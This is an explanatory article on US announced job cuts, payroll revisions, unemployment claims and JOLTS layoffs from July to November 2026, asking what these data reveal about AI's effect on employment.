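# US job cuts at a two-year low in July 2026, and what layoff data show about AI and jobs

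## What was reported in August 2026

US employers announced 33,429 job cuts in July 2026, the fewest in any month for two years. The number comes from the Challenger report, a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that companies pay to help the staff they dismiss find new work. The firm adds up the positions that employers have publicly said they will eliminate, and sorts them by industry and by the main reason the employer gives. Artificial intelligence has been one of those reasons since 2023, so people now read the count both as an early sign of the labor market's health and as a running tally of jobs lost to AI.

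CBS News, in *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026), reported on 6 August that job cuts in July were 46% lower than a year before and the lowest since July 2024. CBS took this and the low number of new unemployment claims as signs that the labor market was still "resilient" despite AI and the inflation set off by the Iran war. One economist it quoted thought that people who had recently lost their jobs were finding new ones as fast as the economy created them.

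According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), the release behind the story, employers had announced 45,849 cuts in June 2026 and 62,075 in July 2025. The low of July 2024 was 25,885. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that AI was "shifting the labor market" but "not dismantling it". Yet AI was also the leading reason employers gave for July's cuts, for the fifth month in a row, accounting for 10,970 of them, or 33%. Fox Business' *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* (2026) reported both the fall in cuts and AI's place as the leading reason in its opening sentence, which is probably the fairest short summary of the release.

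### Announced cuts and actual layoffs

CBS and Fox Business both wrote of "layoffs", and Challenger used the word in its own headline, but the firm counts announced job cuts. A layoff occurs on the day an employer dismisses a worker for reasons other than the worker's conduct. An announced job cut is a plan, which the employer may carry out months later or achieve partly by not replacing people who quit.

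The federal government was an extreme example in 2025. Early that year, many of its workers accepted deferred buyouts, agreeing to leave later in return for continued pay. Official statisticians kept counting them as employed until they formally left in October, as Fox Business explained in *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October*. According to OPB's *The U.S. added just 64,000 jobs in November* (2025), 162,000 of them dropped off the payrolls that month. Total employment fell by 105,000 in October even though private employers were adding jobs. The decisions behind the fall were more than half a year old, and many of these losses were not strictly layoffs because the workers had agreed to go.

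Announced job cuts are few compared with actual layoffs, so they could halve or double without much effect on the total. Haver Analytics, a data provider, put layoffs and discharges across the US at 1.725 million in August 2025. The 33,429 cuts announced in July 2026 equal about 2% of that. The headline 46% fall amounts to about 28,600 positions, less than 2% of the layoffs and discharges in an ordinary month.

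Andy Challenger said that hiring was up 25% over the year, but this figure is also based on announcements rather than actual hires. Employers announced plans to hire 107,500 workers from January to July, up from 86,132 in the same months of 2025. US employers actually hire around five million people a month.

### One month and the year so far

Monthly counts of announced job cuts vary widely because a single large company can change the total. Revell (2026), in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, reported 97,006 announced cuts for May, nearly three times July's number. The May and July headlines, read separately, would therefore give very different impressions of the same summer.

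A year-to-date total smooths out some of this. From January to July 2026, employers announced 477,033 cuts, 41% fewer than the 806,383 in the same months of 2025. But early 2025 was unusual because government cuts, mostly federal, made up 292,294 of the total, compared with 20,752 in 2026. Without government cuts in either year, the fall is about 11%.

HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, mixed up the monthly and seven-month figures. It described the technology sector's 9,867 cuts in July as a 67% increase from a year earlier, but 67% is the rise in the sector's seven-month total, from 89,251 to 149,023. Announced cuts in technology were therefore rising steeply while cuts overall were falling, although July was a quiet month in technology too.

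### The official jobs report

On 7 August, a day after the CBS story, the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics released its monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). Payroll employment, the number of jobs on employers' books outside farming, fell by 23,000 in July. Forecasters had expected a gain of about 80,000, according to Fox Business' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in July* (2026). The Bureau also lowered its estimates of job gains from 129,000 to 63,000 for May and from 57,000 to 20,000 for June, a combined reduction of 103,000. The unemployment rate nevertheless slipped from 4.2% to 4.1%.

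How can jobs disappear in a month when employers announce so few cuts? The payroll figure is a net change:

change in payrolls = people hired − people who quit − people laid off or discharged − other departures, such as retirements

Layoffs are only one part of the net change in payrolls. If hiring slows, payrolls can shrink while layoffs stay flat or even fall. Roughly five million people start jobs in a month and about as many leave them, so a loss of 23,000 jobs means that departures exceeded hires by less than half a percent.

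The change is too small for the survey to detect reliably. The Bureau collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which together cover around 26% of the jobs the survey measures, and it treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. The Bureau said that employment "changed little" in July, so headlines about employers cutting jobs claimed more than the data support.

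The pattern of losses across industries also gives little support to the idea that AI caused the fall. Local public schools lost 50,000 jobs, more than the total net loss, while private employers added 30,000. Retailers cut 19,000 jobs, and Wiseman (2026) noted in *The economy has been weaker than we thought*, an Associated Press report, that restaurants and bars lost another 26,000. AI is a more plausible cause of losses at banks, insurers and other financial firms, which lost 14,000 jobs in July and have lost 121,000 since May 2025. But the Bureau's payroll survey measures jobs, hours and pay by industry, not the reasons for job losses.

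The school figure is seasonally adjusted. Schools cut staff every summer and shops hire before Christmas, so the Bureau estimates the usual change for the time of year and removes it to make months comparable. A seasonally adjusted loss of 50,000 school jobs therefore means that school employment fell by about 50,000 more than it normally does in July. If schools end contracts a few weeks earlier than usual, or start new ones a few weeks later, the adjusted figures drop and then rebound, even though employment hasn't changed lastingly.

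Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, looked into this on the day and saw no sign at first glance of a problem with the seasonal adjustment, since the unadjusted numbers had also fallen in June and July (*U.S. economy lost 23,000 jobs in July as wage growth slowed*, 2026). The August data make a quirk of timing look more likely. Local schools regained 42,000 jobs that month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026), and their employment had shown little net change since January 2025. The Challenger count is a plain sum of announcements with no seasonal adjustment, so July is best compared with earlier Julys.

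### What became of the July loss

The Bureau first estimated that the US lost 23,000 jobs in July, then revised this four weeks later, on 4 September, to a gain of 21,000. It revises each monthly estimate twice, as late replies come in from employers and it recalculates the seasonal factors. On 2 October it lowered its July and August estimates by a combined 60,000 jobs, as Brown and Irwin (2026) reported in *U.S. adds 29,000 jobs in September, unemployment edges up*. July would show a loss of 39,000 if the whole reduction applied to that month, or a gain of 21,000 if none of it did. Both figures are well within the survey's margin of error, and the Bureau will make its annual correction against tax records in February 2027.

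For this reason many economists prefer an average over several months. Jared Bernstein, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calls the three-month average a better guide to the trend. In *August Jobs*, Bernstein (2026) put that average at 71,000 a month for the summer, before the October revision lowered it. The Bureau's first estimate for the three months to July had been 20,000. These numbers are low compared with 2023 and 2024, when 166,000 a month was normal, but they are far from a collapse.

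The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households, and it fell in July even though fewer people were in work. The rate is the number of people without work who are looking for it, divided by the labor force, which is those people plus everyone in work. In June that was 7.094 million out of 169.358 million, or 4.19%. In July it was 6.916 million out of 169.094 million, or 4.09%. The number of unemployed people fell by 178,000, the number in work fell by 87,000, and the labor force shrank by 264,000. If the people who left had all kept looking for work without finding it, the rate would have been 4.24%. This is what Wiseman meant in writing that unemployment dipped only because Americans had left the job market.

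One month of this survey is also weak evidence. A change in its employment count must reach about 650,000 to be significant, and the labor force grew by 683,000 in August, more than reversing July's loss, according to Wiseman (2026) in *Hiring burst of 162,000 jobs in August puts the focus squarely back*. The longer decline is harder to dismiss. By July, the share of adults working or looking for work had fallen 0.7 percentage points since January.

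The puzzling combination of weak job growth and low unemployment seen in July appeared again in November. CBS News reported in *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) that payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and that unemployment edged down to 4%. The November payroll estimate will change too.

### The economic shocks

The "shocks" in the CBS headline included the war with Iran and the wider fighting in the Persian Gulf, which had pushed up energy prices and strained household budgets. By late August inflation was 3.7% on the measure preferred by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has a target of 2%. In September the Fed raised interest rates for the first time in three years. The Trump administration had also imposed heavy tariffs, with the stated aim of creating factory jobs. The war and the tariffs both raise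 costs for employers, and the Challenger report reflects some of this. Transportation companies announced 41,748 cuts from January to July, about four times as many as a year earlier, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed to high costs and shifting trade conditions.

The federal job cuts of 2025 raised that year's total, which made 2026 look calmer by comparison. Job growth was also weak in 2025, when employers added an average of only 9,700 jobs a month, the lowest for any year outside a recession since 2002.

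At the same time, the administration's immigration crackdown and the retirement of the baby boomers were reducing the supply of workers. When the labor force barely grows, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Wiseman cites a Federal Reserve study that estimates the number needed at perhaps close to zero a month, down from 155,000 in 2023 and 2024. Employers who remember the shortages after the pandemic are also reluctant to lay off workers. Either factor could hold down unemployment or layoffs, regardless of AI's effect on jobs.

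This makes the "despite" in the CBS headline hard to assess. Saying that job cuts fell despite AI requires some idea of how many there would have been without it, which a count of announcements cannot provide. The count also misses one way AI might reduce work. Gregory Daco and Lydia Boussour, economists at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, wrote in early September that businesses were turning to technology and AI to do more with their existing staff instead of hiring from a shrinking pool. A company that does this announces no cuts and lays nobody off. The people affected are those it would otherwise have hired. Wiseman wrote that in the same months young people and the unemployed were struggling to find work, while people with jobs had unusual security.

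The July count could therefore be low because AI was having little effect on jobs, because it was affecting hiring rather than layoffs, or because a shortage of workers was hiding its effect. Employers cited AI more than any other reason for the cuts they announced, but it may not have been the actual cause. How much can a low count of job cuts show about AI's effect on work?

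## How announced job cuts are counted, and why July was low

Challenger, Gray & Christmas makes its money by selling outplacement services to companies and individuals, and executive coaching. It publishes the monthly count for free, presumably in return for valuable publicity. Its headlines show little sign of exaggerating layoffs, even though the firm profits from them. They report that cuts "surge" in January and "plunge" in July in much the same tone. The annual totals go back to 1989, eleven years further than JOLTS, the official survey of layoffs.

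### What goes into the count

The count includes only job cuts that become public. *The Timing of Mass Layoff Episodes* (Weingarden, 2017), by a Federal Reserve economist who has worked with the records, describes them as combining all publicly available information on announced layoffs, including media reports and mentions in companies' financial reports. Each entry gives the employer, date, place, number of workers and stated reason. For 2007 to 2012, the records list about 12,000 employers and more than 17,000 rounds of layoffs, affecting some four million workers, or an average of roughly 235 a round.

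CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges and publishes notes on economic releases, instead says the count is based on mass layoff data from state labor departments. Those data may be one source among several, but Weingarden handled the records and is more likely to be right. The count also seems to have no minimum size for a job cut. July's total includes 12 nursing posts at a Bronx hospital system, for which the firm that compiles the count cites a union's press release and a local news story.

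Job cuts must be publicized to be counted, so the records skew toward large companies and miss small layoffs, such as a restaurant letting three cooks go. Weingarden compared about 3,000 companies listed on US stock exchanges and found that only a quarter appeared in the records. Those companies had average quarterly revenue of $3 billion, compared with $432 million for the rest.

Most layoffs are not publicized. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022) reports 17 million private layoffs and discharges a year from 2014 to 2018. Announced cuts came to only 3% of that number.

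Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the number of job cuts an employer announces in the month of the announcement. Some employers give a range or a plan that spans several years, and the firm "records the announced figure", according to a footnote in its report *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026). A plan to cut 10,000 jobs over four years therefore adds 10,000 to the month of the announcement and nothing to later months. The footnote does not specify which end of a range the firm counts.

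An announced job cut may remove a vacancy or a planned post that was never filled, and some cuts never take place, according to CME Group. The count also includes early retirement offers, according to a footnote in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), the release for December 2025. The firm does not appear to subtract cuts that later fall through. It reported 153,074 cuts for October 2025, and its tables still gave that figure ten months later. It does correct its own errors. The December release fixed a comparison in the previous month's report, which had compared the first eleven months of 2025 with all of 2024.

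The state figures need particular care because the firm uses the location given in the announcement, which may be where the layoffs occur or where the company has its headquarters. In 2025 it assigned 303,778 cuts to the District of Columbia, nearly as many as the 308,167 it recorded for government nationwide, though most federal employees work outside the District.

July's table lists 25 reasons for cuts, from market and economic conditions to avian flu, and August's added "cattle shortage", for 2,500 cuts. These categories overlap, which matters most for the artificial intelligence category. A closing has its own causes, and "restructuring" could describe almost anything. If a retailer shuts a warehouse because sales are weak and robots are cheap, the job cuts could fit under three or four headings, and the choice depends largely on the wording of the retailer's press release.

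The published count is not seasonally adjusted. *Layoff Announcements* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, adjusts it using a Census Bureau program. Announcements are seasonal because companies settle their plans at the end of a year and announce many of them early in the next. Since 1989, excluding 2020, when the pandemic distorted the figures, announced cuts have averaged about 204,000 in the first quarter, 152,000 in the second, 167,000 in the third and 186,000 in the fourth. CME Group therefore found the drop from May to June 2026 unsurprising, but a seasonal swing of this size cannot explain a fall of two thirds between May and July.

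### The months of 2026

These are the monthly totals from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, brought up to November with the firm's later releases:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49,795 | 108,435 | +118% |
| February | 172,017 | 48,307 | −72% |
| March | 275,240 | 60,620 | −78% |
| April | 105,441 | 83,387 | −21% |
| May | 93,816 | 97,006 | +3% |
| June | 47,999 | 45,849 | −4% |
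| July | 62,075 | 33,429 | −46% |
| August | 85,979 | 52,881 | −38% |
| September | 54,064 | 43,281 | −20% |
| October | 153,074 | 43,994 | −71% |
| November | 71,321 | 75,321 | +6% |
| December | 35,553 | | |

July's two-year low was only 2,124 cuts below the December 2025 total of 35,553, which the firm had welcomed as the lowest in 17 months and a positive sign. In January 2026, announced cuts rose to 108,435, the most for any January since 2009. Boockvar (2026), in *Challenger jobs report and claims data*, points to the parcel carrier UPS, which was cutting 30,000 jobs as it reduced its business with Amazon, and to Amazon itself, which was cutting 16,000. Together they made up 42% of the January total. In July, one more announcement as large as UPS's would have nearly doubled the count, and the month would not have been a two-year low.

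The simplest explanation for the low July figure is that no employer announced cuts close to the size of those at UPS or Amazon. Technology had the largest total of any industry, and all its companies together announced 9,867 cuts. They had announced 38,242 in May, and that drop accounts for 45% of the fall in the overall count between May and July.

Announced job cuts look less unusual over several months than in July alone. Over the three months to July, employers announced about 58,800 cuts a month, 14% fewer than in the same months of 2025. In the third quarter they announced 129,591, the lowest third-quarter total since 2022. But that is almost the same as the average of about 132,000 for the third quarters of 2013 to 2019, when few people thought the labor market was in trouble or unusually calm.

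Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 but more than in any full year from 2010 to 2019. The workforce has grown since then, so the gap between 2026 and those earlier years is slightly smaller relative to the number of workers.

CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reported that September's 43,281 announced job cuts were the lowest monthly total in four years. July's total was almost 10,000 lower, so the claim can be true only if September is compared with earlier Septembers.

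### How much of the fall came from 2025

Announced cuts from January to July were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, mainly because the 2025 total included large federal cuts early in the year. Government employers, mostly federal, announced 279,445 cuts in the first quarter of 2025, during the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

Government accounts for 271,542 of the total decline of 329,350, or 82%. Taking out further industries changes the picture again:

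| January to July | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 806,383 | 477,033 | −41% |
| Without government | 514,089 | 456,281 | −11% |
| Without government and retail | 433,602 | 443,335 | +2% |
| Without government, retail and technology | 344,351 | 294,312 | −15% |

Retailers announced 80,487 cuts in the first seven months of 2025, as they struggled with tariff uncertainty, higher prices and changing shopping habits, but only 12,946 in the same months of 2026. Without retail and government, total cuts rose slightly. That increase depends entirely on technology, where cuts rose by 67%, as the last row shows. Whether the total rises or falls depends on which industries are excluded, so the increase doesn't show that the apparent improvement was an illusion.

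There is a good case for leaving out government, because one political decision at one employer produced nearly all of its cuts. The case for leaving out retail is weaker, since retailers respond to the same economy as everyone else. The 11% fall is therefore probably the best single figure for the first seven months, though federal policy still affects it somewhat. The firm attributed another 20,976 cuts in 2025 to the loss of federal funding at private companies and nonprofits, and it counts these under those employers' industries rather than under government.

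Federal cuts don't explain the low July total, because the wave of federal announcements had ended well before July 2025. Government employers announced only 3,666 cuts that month and 2,962 a year later. Excluding government, announced cuts fell 48%, from 58,409 to 30,467, slightly more than the 46% fall in the overall total. Of the 30 industries in the firm's table, 23 announced fewer cuts than in July 2025, five announced more, and two, legal and mining, announced none in either month. Media had the largest drop, at 4,104, which was a seventh of the total fall. The fall in announcements was therefore real, though it was measured against a July 2025 total well above the 25,885 cuts announced in July 2024.

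After July, cuts outside government fell further below their 2025 level. CME Group had calculated that they were about 10% lower in the first four months, a pace it called similar. They were 11% lower through July. Challenger, Gray & Christmas calculated a 15% shortfall through August in *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026), and by November the year-to-date shortfall was 22%. Meanwhile, government's share of the total decline shrank from 82% to 59%. Excluding both government and retail, the 2% rise seen in July had become a 16% decline through November.

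Much of this second round of decline comes from the comparison with October 2025, when technology and warehousing companies announced very large cuts. Announced cuts in October 2026 were 71% lower than a year earlier, but 22% lower than the 2015–2025 October average, which CME Group gives as 56,348. Year-to-date cuts were down 44% from a year earlier at the end of October, according to *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026), and down 41% at the end of November.

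### Procter & Gamble in November

November's total of 75,321 was the highest for that month since 2022 and 71% above October's. Consumer products companies led all industries with 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The industry and state totals were probably high for the same reason.

On 19 November, the household goods company Procter & Gamble told investors that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reported that the cuts will include contractors, and that the company presented them as part of a long-running effort to automate its supply chain and lower costs. The company had earlier said that these units had 52,000 employees in 35 countries, according to *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030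 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), a report by the Austrian news outlet trend. Twenty to thirty percent of 52,000 is 10,400 to 15,600 jobs.

If the firm entered a number in that range, Procter & Gamble accounted for 62% to 93% of the month's cuts in consumer products and 66% to 99% of Ohio's. The firm names the company in its account of the month, but the size of the entry is inferred from the company's headcount. The inference also fits the earlier record. Ohio had no announced cuts in July and 8,743 in August, and the firm said that Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder drove August's consumer products total.

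If the inference is right, a large part of the jump in announced US job cuts in November 2026 consists of jobs that will go at some point in the next four years. Many of these jobs would be abroad, some would be held by contractors, and the company may remove some without dismissing anyone. Hardly any of the workers affected would have lost a job in November, and most would live outside Ohio.

Without the plan, which comes from a single slide at an investor conference, the month's count would be between 59,700 and 64,900. The full count was 6% higher than in November 2025, but the reduced count would be 9% to 16% lower. The reduced count would still be well above October's, and above the November average of 47,421 for 2015 to 2025. Other industries were also cutting more. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their most in any month on record and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial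 crisis. Health care companies announced 7,345, their most since January. Fourteen of the 30 industries announced more cuts than a year before. Announced cuts were therefore higher in November than in the preceding months, but the size of the increase depends on how the plan is counted.

WARN notices, which the law requires larger employers to give before a mass layoff, are a firmer record because they show who will be out of work, where and when. Among the notices for December that Blake lists, Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream gave notice for 1,095 workers in Bakersfield, California, and 448 in Tulare, with a date of 19 December.

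### Announced hiring plans

The same release also includes a count of hiring plans, which has all the weaknesses of the job-cut count to a greater degree. Employers rarely issue press releases about ordinary recruitment, but they do announce hiring for a new factory or the holiday season. Of the 507,647 hires employers announced in 2025, 372,520 (73%) were seasonal.

The comparison with 2025 therefore varies widely depending on when retailers publish their holiday plans. Announced hiring was up 25% through July, 37% through August, 3% through September and 36% through November. CBS based one of its main points on the September figure, but data from a few weeks earlier or later would have led to a very different one.

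July's 25% increase was also from a low base. In the first seven months of 2022, employers announced plans to hire 741,089 people, about seven times as many as in the same months of 2026. Andy Challenger said in September that employers were planning to hire more than in 2025, but that "it doesn't appear those positions are being filled quickly". Aerospace and defense companies announced the most hires in both July and August, and manufacturers accounted for 46% of August's hiring plans, which suggests that demand grew mostly for factory workers.

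### Whether announcements predict layoffs

A count that catches 3% of layoffs could still be useful if those layoffs rise and fall with the rest. WARN notices catch even fewer, about 1.5% of private layoffs, but still help predict changes in the labor market. Krolikowski and Lunsford, economists who did this research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states. When the number of workers under notice rose in a state, new claims for unemployment benefits rose and employment fell, most predictably over the following two months. Adding the notices to a standard model also improved its forecasts of the national unemployment rate. The Challenger count's small share of layoffs is therefore not a serious objection to using it. A bigger worry is that companies decide for themselves what to announce and how far ahead, whereas the law roughly fixes which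 employers must file a WARN notice and when.

Tests of the Challenger count are less substantial, and the older ones are more favorable to it. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Layoffs Jumped* (2005) found an 84% inverse correlation over ten years between announced cuts and the change in payrolls, both measured over three months, so job growth tended to weaken when announcements rose. But those ten years included the 2001 recession, when announced cuts tripled in a year to nearly two million, and any series that triples in a recession will correlate with payrolls over a period that includes it. The result shows that the count can distinguish a slump from a boom, but it is much weaker evidence that a move from 60,000 to 33,000 is meaningful.

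Econbrowser ran a more demanding test in February 2026. It compared seasonally adjusted job-cut announcements with the official count of layoffs and discharges, using quarterly data that excluded the pandemic. A Granger test found that past announcements improved forecasts of layoffs beyond what past layoffs alone could provide. A result that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, though it does not show that announcements cause layoffs. Econbrowser inferred that layoffs should rise going into 2026. New claims for unemployment benefits were still low in early August, which suggests that no large rise had occurred by then.

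Announced job cuts have given other false signals of recession. Econbrowser's *The Layoff Announcement-Labor Force Ratio and Recessions, 1989-2025* (2026) divided announced cuts by the size of the labor force and compared the ratio with the dates of recessions. Announcements rose before each recession or in its first quarter, but they also jumped in 1998, 2011 and 2015, and no recession followed.

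October 2025 looks like another such case. Employers announced 153,074 cuts that month, the most for any October since 2003, and stocks fell on the news. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Challenging The Challenger Report*, a market commentary, reported that estimated new claims for unemployment benefits had meanwhile fallen from 231,000 to 218,000 in the last full week of the month. The comparison was slightly unfair, because people cannot claim benefits until they lose their jobs. Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* found that announcements and WARN notices typically run about two months ahead of claims. But claims did not later rise on a comparable scale. In April 2026, the American Staffing Association's *Weekly Staffing Research Outlook* still reported that announcements were "not fully translating" into higher unemployment.

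By November 2025, the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) had concluded that announced cuts and actual layoffs had become less closely linked, and that WARN filings were the better guide to layoffs. WARN filings had also risen in October, but by less than announced cuts. Nobody seems to have established why the link weakened. Companies may be announcing more plans like Procter & Gamble's, which are global, run over a long period and rely partly on not replacing people who leave. They may also be announcing cuts more often to please investors.

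Layoff announcements also depend on companies' recent revenue. Weingarden matched the firm's records for 2007 to 2012 to the quarterly accounts of listed companies and found that a fall of about ten percentage points in a company's revenue growth raised its chance of announcing a layoff in the same quarter by about half a percentage point. That is a sizable effect, since companies announced layoffs in fewer than 3% of quarters. Revenue in each of the four previous quarters had an additional effect. Companies apparently wait until bad results accumulate before cutting jobs, because firing and rehiring are expensive.

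If large companies still behave this way, July's low count reflected their sales over the preceding year more than anything that happened in July, including the latest AI models. The count would then be a fairly good sign that big employers were not in distress, but it would not show much about how a new technology was affecting their demand for labor. Goldman's two-month rule also implies few new benefit claims around September, and more in January 2027 after November's jump, although the Procter & Gamble workers, who have until 2030, are unlikely to be among those claimants.

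## What official records show about layoffs and hiring

Claims for unemployment benefits are the fastest official evidence on layoffs. People who lose a job apply to a state unemployment office, states report their totals, and the Labor Department usually publishes the national figure on Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. The figure is a full count of applications, so it has no sampling error, unlike the surveys behind most labor statistics. But the department also adjusts it for seasonal patterns, which is the main reason a single week is hard to interpret.

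### Claims at their lowest since 1969

In the week ending 18 July 2026, 187,000 people filed initial claims for unemployment benefits, the fewest since the week ending 6 September 1969 (Ott, 2026, *U.S. filings for unemployment aid fall to 187,000 last week*). Forecasters had expected 215,000. Claims stayed around 200,000 a week from mid-September, then dropped to 181,000 in the week ending 28 November, the fewest since May 1969 (ABC News, 2026, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*). Claims had not exceeded 230,000 in any week of the year.

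Both lows came in weeks when claims are hard to adjust for seasonal patterns. Carmakers often close plants in July to retool, and the dates change from year to year, so the Labor Department has to guess how many claims are normal for a given week. In Axios' *That 1969 jobless claims feeling*, Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said seasonal factors might have affected July's figure "at the margins". The November week included Thanksgiving, when offices close and people put off filing. The Labor Department scales up the raw count to allow for this, but can easily scale it up too much or too little. Thomas Simons of the financial firm Jefferies called the 181,000 figure "good, but difficult to trust".

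A four-week average removes some of this noise. In mid-July it was 207,500, so the three weeks before the record had averaged about 214,000, and July's low was largely a one-week dip. November's low is better supported, because the four-week average was 194,000 and even the first two of those weeks averaged only about 203,000. A chart in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows that the four-week average has mostly been between 200,000 and 240,000 since the start of 2022.

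The comparison with 1969 also understates how low claims are, because the labor force has roughly doubled since then. July's 187,000 claims came to about one for every 900 people in the labor force. The same number in 1969 would have been about one for every 450. Axios concluded that July's claims were easily the lowest on record relative to the number of workers. Eligibility rules have changed a good deal since 1969, so the comparison is rough, but it would take a very large change in the rules to reverse the result.

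### Who does not file

Many people who lose their jobs never show up in the claims data. Some receive severance pay, some don't qualify, and some find the application too cumbersome, as Brown (2026) explains in *Labor Department marks low layoffs milestone*. Others find new work before they apply.

At July's four-week average, a 31-day month brings about 920,000 initial claims for unemployment benefits. JOLTS, the official survey of job turnover, put layoffs and discharges in July at 1,666,000, which works out to roughly 55 claims for every 100 people dismissed. Part of the gap arises because JOLTS includes people fired for misconduct, who often can't claim.

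A gap of this size would matter less if it were constant, because claims would still rise and fall with layoffs. Brown points out that claims surged along with layoffs in the recessions that followed the financial crisis and the pandemic, and that the absence of a surge now is "hard to dismiss". This is a good argument against widespread layoffs, but a weaker one against a small rise in layoffs among well-paid office workers, who are more likely than most to get severance and whose benefits replace only a small part of their salary.

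Continuing claims, the number of people still drawing unemployment benefits after their first week, were just under 1.8 million in the week ending 11 July. That was about a quarter of the 6.9 million people unemployed that month. The rest included people who had quit, were looking for work after a break or were looking for a first job, none of whom can normally claim. It also included people whose benefits had run out, which in most states happens after 26 weeks or sooner. Continuing claims therefore fall both when people find jobs and when their benefits run out before they find one, so a low number doesn't necessarily mean that people are finding work.

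### How JOLTS measures layoffs and hires

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) comes closer than any other official source to counting layoffs. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of about 21,000 workplaces how many jobs they had open on the last business day of the month and how many people joined and left that month. *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the bureau's release for July, divides the people who left into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations such as retirements.

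"Layoffs and discharges" covers downsizing and closures, but also firings for misconduct, the end of seasonal jobs, and unpaid suspensions of more than seven days, even if the employer later calls the worker back. The survey does not separate these. Ordinary turnover that would occur with or without AI makes up an unknown but probably large part of the monthly total.

The Bureau counts agency staff and contractors under the company that employs them, rather than the one where they work. If a bank replaces an outsourced call center with a chatbot, any layoffs appear under the call-center company's industry, and the bank's figures don't change.

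New businesses take about a year to enter the list the Bureau samples from. The Bureau fills the gap with a model based on how many businesses opened and closed in earlier years, which works well only if the present resembles the past. It also adjusts JOLTS so that hires minus separations roughly match the change in payroll employment from its larger survey of employers. In the July release, hires fell short of separations by 18,000, close to the loss of 23,000 jobs that the payroll survey then showed. The two numbers are close mostly because of the adjustment, so the JOLTS number doesn't confirm the payroll figure, which the Bureau revised to a gain three days later.

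### The scale of layoffs and hires

Employers laid off or discharged 1,666,000 people in July 2026, or 1.0% of all employees, and hired 5,054,000, or 3.2%. In October, the latest month with figures, they hired 5.37 million people, down from 5.47 million in September, according to *Job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, puts October layoffs at 1,567,000. That is consistent with the 1% rate in Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, which describes the rate as near a historic low.

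The table sets these figures beside the announced job cuts for the same months. The last column is a comparison of size only.

| Month | Layoffs and discharges | Hires | Announced cuts | Announced cuts relative to layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,772,000 | 5,225,000 | 62,075 | 3.5% |
| April 2026 | 1,667,000 | 5,215,000 | 83,387 | 5.0% |
| May 2026 | 1,761,000 | 5,252,000 | 97,006 | 5.5% |
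| June 2026 | 1,785,000 | 5,332,000 | 45,849 | 2.6% |
| July 2026 | 1,666,000 | 5,054,000 | 33,429 | 2.0% |
| October 2026 | 1,567,000 | 5,370,000 | 43,994 | 2.8% |

Layoffs stay near 1.7 million a month while announced cuts swing widely. Between May and July, announced cuts fell by 66% and layoffs fell by 5%. Over the year to July, announced cuts fell by 46%, the figure in the headlines, while layoffs fell by 6%, or 106,000 people. Even that drop in layoffs may be noise, since the Bureau described layoffs as "little changed" between June and July, when they fell by 119,000.

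In December 2025, Fortune reported that employers had announced 1.17 million job cuts in eleven months. JOLTS showed roughly 1.7 million layoffs in a single month, a pace that comes to nearly 19 million over eleven months, so announced cuts were about 6% of the total. Fortune mistakenly gave 1.7 million as the number of people laid off "over the same period", which made announced cuts look like most of all layoffs.

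The industry figures help explain why layoffs caused by AI would be slow to show up in JOLTS. Construction, restaurants, hotels and entertainment accounted for about 438,000 of July's layoffs, or 26%. Finance and insurance had 14,000, and information, which includes publishing, telecoms and some technology companies, had 40,000. Those two industries made up about 3% of the total. If their layoffs doubled, the national total would rise by only 54,000. The Bureau had just called the total little changed after it moved by more than twice that amount.

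Finance also shows how an industry can shrink with hardly any layoffs. In July 2025, banks, insurers and similar companies hired 151,000 people and lost the same number. A year later they hired 92,000 and lost 106,000. Most of the people who left had quit, and the companies did not replace all of them. Layoffs had fallen from 37,000 to 14,000, low enough that finance would have looked like one of the safest industries in the country by that measure alone.

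Monthly figures for a single industry vary a lot in a sample of this size, so the finance figures need support from other data. The same release provides a little support, as the hiring rate fell in July at workplaces with 5,000 or more employees while their layoff rate showed little or no change. But Irwin reported that job openings rose in October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, and noted that these are among the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. The finance and insurance increase is suspiciously large for an industry that had 285,000 openings in July, and some of it may well disappear in later months.

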